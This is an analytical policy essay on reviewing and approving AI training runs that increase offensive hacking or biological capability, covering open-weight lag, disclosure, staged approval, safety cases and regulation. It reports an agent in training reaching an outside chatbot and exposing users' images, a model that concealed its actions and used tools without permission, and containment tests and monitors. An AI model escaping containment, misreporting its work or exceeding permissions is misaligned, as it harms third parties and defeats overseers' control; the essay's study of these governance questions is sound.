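Supporters of offensive training sometimes argue that restraint is futile because another developer will soon produce the same ability. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a milder claim in *The Defender's Window*. He says that OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in 2026, and that open-weight models were already only a few months behind. The "defender's window" is the temporary head start this gap gives defenders. OpenAI sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt, so the claim deserves an independent check.

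Measurements from outside the company broadly agree with it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Epoch AI measured the lag in general ability, and later in cybersecurity alone.

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI: general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
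| AISI: short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI: simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI: cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump as quickly. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

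Copying is therefore fast but not immediate, and the value of the months in between depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose defenders need *f* months to find a flaw and write a fix, and then a share *r* of the remaining vulnerable systems installs it each month. If attackers obtain an equally capable model after *L* months, then:

share still exposed = (1 − *r*)^(*L* − *f*)

The table assumes that finding and fixing the flaw takes one month. The patching rates are invented. In the last row, 80% of systems are ordinary computers, patched at a rate of 50% a month, and 20% are old equipment, patched at 2% a month.

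| Share patched each month | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 74% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% |
| Mixed: ordinary computers and old equipment | 29% | 19% |

With no head start, every system would be exposed. At a patching rate of 20% a month, a four-month head start protects nearly half of them, and three more months halve the number still exposed. Delay therefore brings a substantial benefit even if copying is certain. But it helps little where hardly anyone patches. In the mixed case, old equipment makes up about two-thirds of the exposed systems after four months and over nine-tenths after seven, so its owners need replacements or isolation from the internet more than they need extra time.

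The calculation favors defenders in some ways. It covers only one flaw, while a capable model keeps finding new ones, and it ignores attackers who learn from the patch. It also assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model, but some misuse closed ones. Anthropic reports that among the actors it studied who used AI for cyber operations, the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. A state might also have a strong private model or steal one. If thieves copy the weights as soon as training ends, defenders have no head start, and the training run has made the attacks happen sooner.

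Keeping a finished model away from attackers while defenders use it lengthens the defenders' head start. Postponing the training run may not, because defenders also get the model later. Postponement shortens the head start if rivals progress independently, but it delays rivals too if they depend on copying the leader. The measured lags can't be used to tell which is true, because they cover only cases where the leader did not wait. Postponing a run makes most sense when the developer cannot yet contain the model, or when defenders would not be ready to act on its findings.

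### What to publish, and who should have access

The argument over publishing the bird flu research was mostly about the methods sections of two papers. An AI developer has more to publish than a paper, and can release some of it without releasing everything. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, proposes a graded approach to hazardous biosecurity findings in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. Low-risk work proceeds normally, while high-risk work may continue without publication of sensitive methods or data. Researchers repeat the assessment during and after the project, which would suit a training run whose results are hard to foresee.

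Applied to an offensive training run, the same approach might lead to different decisions about each part.

| Material | Value to defenders | Value to attackers | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run and adapt the model privately | The whole capability, permanently | Withhold while defenders make repairs |
| Training environments and graders | They can train defensive models and check the developer's claims | Much of the recipe for a similar model | Share with vetted researchers |
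| Records of successful attacks | They can study how attacks unfold | Ready-made training examples | Restrict, even in small quantities |
| Test results | They learn what to prepare for | Little, if the results omit methods | Publish promptly |
| Flaws the model finds | They can repair their software | A way in | Tell the software's maker first |

Wei and colleagues improved a model's hacking with only 33 examples, so even small collections of attack records deserve protection. Test results should still be published, because defenders need them to judge how urgently to act.

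Withholding weights has drawbacks. AISI points out that organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer cannot later change or withdraw it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help in an emergency, but most victims will have far less expertise than an AI company.

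Price also matters, because a cheaper model would help a small charity check its website and help a criminal try many more targets. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro.

Vetted access is a middle course. The developer checks defenders' identity and purpose, then lets them use the model through its own servers, which gives them a head start without releasing the weights. OpenAI plans to limit or revoke such access if it detects misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

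Such a scheme works only if it includes the organisations that most need help. Large software companies can apply easily and have engineers to act on what the model finds. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. This should help them find flaws, but a small hospital may also need someone to install the fixes.

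The restricted period also has to be long enough for repairs. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks. Even if those partners had found and fixed a flaw on the first day, a patching rate of 20% a month would have protected only about 11% of systems by the time the weights came out. A developer could instead keep the weights private until an agreed share of important systems had installed the fixes.

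## Approval, stopping and enforcement

Weighing a training run's benefits against its risks achieves little unless someone has the power to refuse the run, and to stop it later if the risks prove larger than expected. In US biology, the funding agency can withhold or withdraw the money. The leading AI developers mostly pay for their own training, so the people who decide whether a run goes ahead usually work for the company that wants it.

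### One approval or several

Under the 2026 biological policy, the most important decision comes before the work begins. A reviewer who approved a training run this way, once and in advance, would have to rely on a forecast, which for a general model like Mythos Preview can be made months ahead.

Under staged approval, she would let the run continue to an agreed point, have testers examine a checkpoint, and then decide about the next stretch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside evaluators already want third-party testing during training. Oversight in biology is similar, with a duty to halt when results change the risk, but its evaluations are slower because they are yearly. A year would be too long for AI, since the hacking tasks that models can complete grow almost sixfold in that time on AISI's February trend.

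Staged approval costs time if training stops during each check:

total time = first review + training + number of checks × length of a check

The table compares three arrangements for a hypothetical run that needs 120 days of training. In the second and third, testers check the model after 30, 60 and 90 days of training.

| Arrangement | Total time | Most training between approved versions |
|---|---|---|
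| One 90-day review before the run | 210 days | 120 days |
| A 30-day review, then three 5-day checks with training stopped | 165 days | 30 days |
| The same, but training continues during the checks | 150 days | 35 days |

Several short reviews can therefore take less time than a single long one and give the reviewer much better information. Letting training continue during the checks saves 15 days, but it adds five more days in which the model may have changed without anyone's approval. That seems reasonable for ordinary training, but less so for a run that rewards the model for breaking into computers.

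Approval is harder to refuse later in the run than at the start. By the third check, the developer has spent most of its budget and wants a finished model, so the pressure to continue is highest. A refusal at that point also leaves a capable checkpoint that someone has to guard. The first approval must therefore still settle whether the developer's containment is good enough for the whole run.

### Safety cases for training

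On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which is a form of staged approval. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's proposal moves the argument earlier, to when the system is still changing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already counted training and fine-tuning among the activities that a developer should be able to justify.

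The technical part of OpenAI's guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express describes the main measures:

- **Alignment:** People and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise attempts to cheat. The developer also measures how often a model recognises a test, with thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment:** Checkpoints from frontier runs attack the barriers around the training environment, so that the developer can find and close gaps.
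- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misbehaviour and alerts someone on call, and the developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a training run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The developer would also be able to trace where else it had used a misaligned model, such as to produce data or grade other models, because stopping one run does not undo its effects on other models.

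These rules would make it harder to start a run without thinking, and they would identify who was responsible if the run went wrong. But everyone with a veto works for the developer, and two of the three posts exist mainly to advance its research. The newsletter thezvi would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the power to refuse.

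OpenAI does have reviewers above that level. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next, and the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board may oversee those decisions. "May" is OpenAI's word, so the involvement of either body seems to be optional. However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee can halt a release, and that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had used its authority to delay some.

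OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. A developer has to argue about a model whose properties the training will change, without the kind of known properties an aircraft engineer can rely on when assessing a wing. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment.

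For an offensive training run, the larger gap is that the argument's three requirements, alignment, containment and monitoring, only protect against what a model might do against its developer's wishes. A hacking tool like the one in case B could satisfy all three by staying inside its environment and obeying instructions, and still be dangerous in the hands of a customer or a thief. The managers could approve it without considering whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

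### Ninety days in a fast industry

The biological panel aims to finish a review within 90 days. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it began the rollout 27 days later, on 3 September. A 90-day review opened on the day of the announcement would have ended on 5 November. The 30-day review that biologists can get in an emergency would have ended on 6 September, three days after the rollout began.

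By 5 November, the panel would have been reporting on a model that OpenAI had already built upon. By then the company had developed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and decided not to release it. GPT-6 Cyber came out on the day the review would have ended.

This comparison makes the biological timetable look somewhat worse than it is, because a biologist waits the 90 days before the experiment, whereas Astra already existed on 7 August. A developer that applied while still preparing its data and computers might lose no time. But the reviewers would then be assessing a plan instead of a model, and plans can also go out of date, since on AISI's February trend the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 55% in 90 days.

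Anthropic has shown that a developer can wait longer than 27 days. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, almost half of the 90-day biological review period. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One company could therefore lose its lead by waiting 90 days, but if every leading company had to wait, their order need not change. Developers outside the rule could still gain ground. Open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly four to seven months in hacking, so a 90-day wait could close between two-fifths and three-quarters of that gap if their makers did not depend on copying the leaders.

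### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic stopped or postponed training or withheld a release. These decisions are the best evidence on how stopping rules might work, although neither company was following a formal rule that outsiders could apply.

| Company and month | What stopped | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Cyber risks |
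| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse test results on deception and on acting without permission |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |
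| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Need to get better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's September pause came after the harm had spread outside the company. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) covers Anthropic's decision. A separate InfoCom article cites a TechCrunch report that the agent's use of the chatbot exposed images belonging to the chatbot's users. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came at an earlier stage, since internal tests had found the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would use outside tools without asking, as quoted by thezvi.

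Anthropic's postponement is the only one in the table that came before a model's initial training and was not prompted by an incident. Amodei said the company acted "proactively", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The company was using the time for safety and security work. Dozens of its technical staff had already moved to that work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

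In all five cases, the company decided to stop and controlled when to start again. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it was not satisfied by January. OpenAI's position was less clear. When it cited its September pause at the end of November, TechCrunch had to ask whether the pause was still in force. In biology, suspected DGOF research must be reported within 24 hours, which at least lets the government learn of the problem while it can still influence what happens next.

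Withholding a release also does less than stopping a training run. OpenAI hopes to use the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning, so its weights remain in use even though the release was cancelled. Reusing that model may be sensible if Astra's faults came from the later training, but concerns about theft or escape remain.

OpenAI points out that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. The company presents this as a reason for common rules. It is a good reason, because a developer that stops alone takes on all of the disadvantage, while its rivals also benefit from the added safety.

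### What makes a refusal binding

Oversight of dual-use biological research relies on the threat of losing federal funding, which few universities could easily do without. No AI authority has equivalent power over how developers train their models, although several have some power over what happens after training.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require its provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from training it elsewhere.

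American states have concentrated on making developers keep their own safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier training run costs. Legislators in Illinois and California have also turned to outside audits. An audit can show that a developer ignored its own framework, but it can stop a training run only if the auditor works during the run and someone can act on the findings.

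OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. This suggests that a developer can follow both sets of rules without seeking anyone's approval for a training run that increases offensive capability, although a regulator may interpret the rules more broadly than OpenAI does.

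*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a rough consensus on frontier AI regulation but finds that states and countries disagree on key definitions and scope. Such details have often held up legislation. They matter a great deal for training runs because a law that covers "deployment" may or may not cover a developer's own staff using a model to write code.

At the federal level, informal pressure has sometimes worked like a licensing requirement. An executive order of mid-2026 set up voluntary testing of frontier models, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that this became mandatory preapproval in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and apparently had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few US companies. The government could stop a release, but the author says that nobody,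 including officials, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It sets out commitments on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Amodei supports the accord, but argues that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments.

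Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". The body could write technical rules faster than a legislature, and expulsion might embarrass a member, but it could not bind a company that never joined. Competitors who agree to slow down may also risk breaking antitrust law, though thezvi thinks this risk disappears if they are responding to a law or a lawsuit.

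Lawsuits may become a way to stop training. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved OpenAI's safeguards. A judge who granted the order would be making something close to an approval decision, without a panel of experts or a settled standard. Some commentators doubt that the request is compatible with the First Amendment. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on industry-wide policies.

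| Arrangement | Who can refuse or stop | What gives the decision force | Reach over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological policy | Funding agency | Loss of federal money | Not applicable, but covers experiments in advance |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines and removal from the market | Mostly indirect |
| California's SB 53 | No one in advance | Civil penalties for breaking a published framework | Depends on the framework |
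| White House accord | The company | Reputation | As far as the company chooses |
| Planned standards body | Undecided | Probably membership | Undecided |

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each proposed a way to close this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He suggests a law with five elements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary, describes the first two. A developer would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run mandatory tests for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government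 could then block training, internal use or release, subject to a defined administrative process.

Amodei's third element is evaluators inside each company, with access similar to its employees'. The fourth is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new, more capable model to help improve future ones. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the wait for Astra had begun on 7 August, it would have ended between 6 October and 5 November. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. The fifth element would let the government block training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

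This goes well beyond Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let the government block or delay deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that the June version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending test would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research but earn little from AI. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. If enacted, the "imminent" requirement would be hard to apply to a training run that had not started.

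The power to block training after a risk assessment is the closest of the five elements to dual-use review. But biologists must wait for the panel's review, whereas Amodei describes a government that may intervene. Unless the law also required developers to wait for an answer, they could start a training run while officials were still reading the assessment.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before a model crossed each threshold. The first threshold would concern monitoring, because OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A News quotes the authors as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. But as InfoCom notes,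 the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It also leaves open who developers would have to show their safeguards to.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the logarithm of this measure, which is the average of the prediction error described earlier. Assuming natural logarithms, it converts into a typical probability:

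typical probability given to the right fragment = *e*^(−log-perplexity)

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

A reviewer could use such a figure much as legislators use computing power, and it has the advantage of also reflecting better training methods. It is available right after initial training, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at that point. However, small changes in the figure have accompanied very large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

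A more serious problem for offensive training runs is that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers teach models to write code and solve problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If GPT-6 Cyber and Astra share the same initial training, they would get the same score, whatever OpenAI then taught one of them about hacking. A limit based on perplexity could therefore cover a general model like the one in case C but would miss the extra training in cases A and B. OpenAI intends to combine the measure with other evaluations, and would have to rely entirely on those to detect the extra training.

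The figures are also hard to compare or check. OpenAI measured them on internal code that outsiders cannot see. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Microsoft's head of AI, developers' scores are not directly comparable. It also reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

Some politicians consider any such approval system too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge individual training runs above that threshold, but they would still have to decide which planned models would cross it.

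### Developers as judges, and the alternatives

One objection to internal approval is that developers judge their own work while competing to release it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and said in October that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames a culture of hurrying from launch to launch and wants developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which supports his view. However, internal reviewers did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer's self-interest does not always determine the decision.

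Outside reviewers have different weaknesses. Hyperdimensional reported that staff at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos Preview appeared, and its author knew of no one in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody else controls. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI's private test for Astra used 20 flaws. Buying that many unpublished flaws could cost $1 million to $2 million, but OpenAI avoided the expense by using flaws that had recently become public.

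Outside assessors' access depends largely on the developer's goodwill. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo may publish even unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

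Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI, which is longer than a biological review takes and more than four times as long as the period between the first warning about Astra and its rollout. The team's task is narrower than an approval decision. It will examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice, but no one has asked it whether a training run that makes a model better at hacking should take place.

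Critics also doubt that outsiders are independent. Hot Air claims that the institutions Amodei wants to rely on have ties to Anthropic through funding, friendship and marriage. The article mostly uses this to attack his motives, but the concern is fair because the field is small and many evaluators have worked for developers or depend on their cooperation. Public funding and disclosure of interests, which the biological policy requires of its panel, would reduce the problem.

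The objections to government review are easier to meet than the objections to leaving approval with developers. A government can hire experts, pay for tests and give reviewers a legal right to see what they need. If those reviewers are already inside the company when a run begins, they do not have to learn everything about it in the last 27 days. More staff or better paperwork would not remove the developer's interest in the outcome. Developers are still best placed to write the safety case and to halt a run within minutes, so they should keep both duties. But when a run is expected to produce a serious increase in offensive capability, someone who does not profit from the model should have to agree before it begins and before it resumes after a serious breach.

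## What a new review category would need

An outside reviewer can refuse a dangerous training run only if a rule requires the run to be reviewed. The biological categories would often select the wrong runs, and thresholds for computing power and revenue miss small runs that make a model more dangerous. Researchers have proposed several other ways to decide what needs review. Most of these proposals concern biology, where the debate over dual use is oldest, but a regulator could adapt parts of them to hacking.

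### Capabilities, data and reports

One approach starts from what a model can do. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of AI abilities that correspond to each type of dangerous research in the 2024 US policy. It recommends that governments and developers test models for these abilities before release, whichever pathogen is involved, starting with abilities that could help cause a pandemic. Developers would know in advance the thresholds and the precaution each one requires, such as restricted access or a government assessment of risks and benefits.

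Most of this was a forecast when they wrote it. Of the abilities they listed, scientists had fully demonstrated only one, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Making a design to test it risks an accident, so they want harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A test before release also comes too late to inform the decision to begin training.

Some of the same researchers had earlier suggested selecting models for review partly by their inputs. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a US federal agency evaluate two kinds of biological model before release, regardless of who funded them. The first kind is trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations and a very large quantity of biological data. The second is trained with less computing power but uses especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as records that link a virus's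 genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. A developer knows what data it plans to use, so a reviewer could identify models of the second kind before training.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying controls earlier, to the data itself. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, named in the style of the laboratory biosafety levels but otherwise unrelated to them.

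| Level | Kind of data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on properties such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on properties such as transmissibility, for families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
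| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. They could not take away the weights of a model they trained there on highly hazardous data.

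Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. A lead researcher would classify a project's data before collecting it, an institutional or regional committee would check the decision, and the board would handle the most worrying types of experiment. The rules would cover privately funded scientists too, but only for newly created data. Policymakers would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. That exception is sensible, since health agencies need to share data quickly, but nobody could withdraw the data once the outbreak ended.

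Support for the scheme is somewhat narrower than press coverage suggests. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls, and the companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), calls what they endorsed an "entreaty".

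Two broader proposals would extend the existing idea of dual-use research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its one-page briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, asks Congress to apply dual-use oversight to computational and private research. It expects the Department of Commerce and the funding agencies to play key roles, but does not say which projects would qualify or who would review them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would extend the idea to powerful generative AI as a class. In addition to the misuse tests mentioned earlier, they want independent testers to look for accidental harm, and they want all the test results published with the model.

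Coordinated reporting would collect information instead of requiring permission. A security researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. Under a similar system for AI, anyone who found that a model had a dangerous ability, such as the developer, an outside tester or an academic, would tell a central government office, which would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare. The system wouldn't need forecasts, because people would report what they had already observed. Unlike most software flaws, though, an ability that attackers already have can't be patched.

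| Proposal | What triggers it | Who reviews | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: Pannu and colleagues | A model's ability to help cause a pandemic | Governments and developers, using shared tests | Decades of debate about dual-use biology |
| Data levels: Bloomfield and colleagues | Creation of a listed kind of data | A local committee or the national board | Experiments that left viral data out of training |
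| Wider dual-use oversight: Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Unspecified | Unspecified | No evidence of its own |
| Generative AI as dual use: Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Work on powerful generative models | Independent testers, perhaps under self-regulation | An analogy with biology |
| Coordinated reporting | Discovery of a dangerous ability | A government office and the agencies it alerts | Practice in software security |

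### What leaving out viral data achieves

Controls on data have the most direct experimental support of the five. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep learning from large datasets. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that read genetic sequences, found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than model size for viral tasks. One small model improved by 67.5% after training on more diverse data. These findings favour triggering review based on a model's training data rather than its size.

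Some developers already leave viral data out of training. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect complex organisms, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both models did poorly on some viral tasks.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of one design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one version on all the data and others without some or all of the viral proteins. In one test, they had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory results. A score of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

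Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score on viral tests by 0.124 and hardly affected its scores on other proteins. The gap widened as the models grew.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins, smallest to largest model | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Most of the loss came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the family that includes influenza, the average score fell by only 0.018. When predicting hidden parts of a protein, models also tended to lose most on the families they had been best at. So an exclusion may barely reduce a model's performance on a virus it already handles badly, and the effect on one family doesn't reliably predict the effect on another.

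The protection was also cheap to remove. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. They worked out the price from the number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved) × price of chip time

Restoring the largest model took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip running at 34% of a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second needs about 20 hours for this, which costs just under $80 at $4 an hour. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the model's original training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, so undoing the exclusion took roughly 0.4% as many operations. A developer can also recover some of the lost performance without the excluded data. Fine-tuning the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins.

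Excluding data from training therefore gives a published model weak protection if anyone can download that data. This is a reason to control the data too, and one result suggests that narrow controls could work. Removing some virus families mostly harmed predictions for those families, so a regulator might restrict a few without spoiling models for the rest. However, the experiment covered one model design, with a single training run for each version, and it measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Two of the researchers also helped write the data framework, although their finding that the lost ability can be recovered with few resources is unfavorable to data exclusion as a safeguard.

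Controls on new data cannot reach the many viral sequences that are already public. The framework depends on the idea that new laboratory measurements, such as how a mutation changes a virus's behaviour, will matter more than sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if this worked more widely. Regulators could also restrict the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from the non-profit NTI to match checks on users to each biological tool's risk level.

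Data controls work less well for hacking, because a developer does not need a rare dataset to teach a model to attack software. The model can generate its own examples by practising on ordinary programs. For such runs, a reviewer should look at the training environment and its grader rather than a dataset.

### Assembling the parts

A category for AI training could combine these ideas. A run would go to review if any one of three triggers applied:

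- its purpose is offensive, because the grader rewards successful attacks or the design of more dangerous biological agents;
- its inputs include listed material, such as data on human viruses or records of successful attacks;
- its developer forecasts, or tests reveal, a gain in offensive capability above a set number of points.

The reviewer can check the first two before training, but only the third would cover a general model like the one in case C.

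Testers would measure the gain as described earlier, with the same tools and budget for both models and no refusals. The baseline model would have to be one that a reviewer had examined, because otherwise a series of small unreviewed releases could keep raising the baseline. For fine-tuning, the baseline would be the last reviewed version, which may be older than the one the developer started from. For a new general model, it would be the strongest reviewed model that attackers can already use. For a virus model, testers could adapt the tests in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which cover sequence prediction, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

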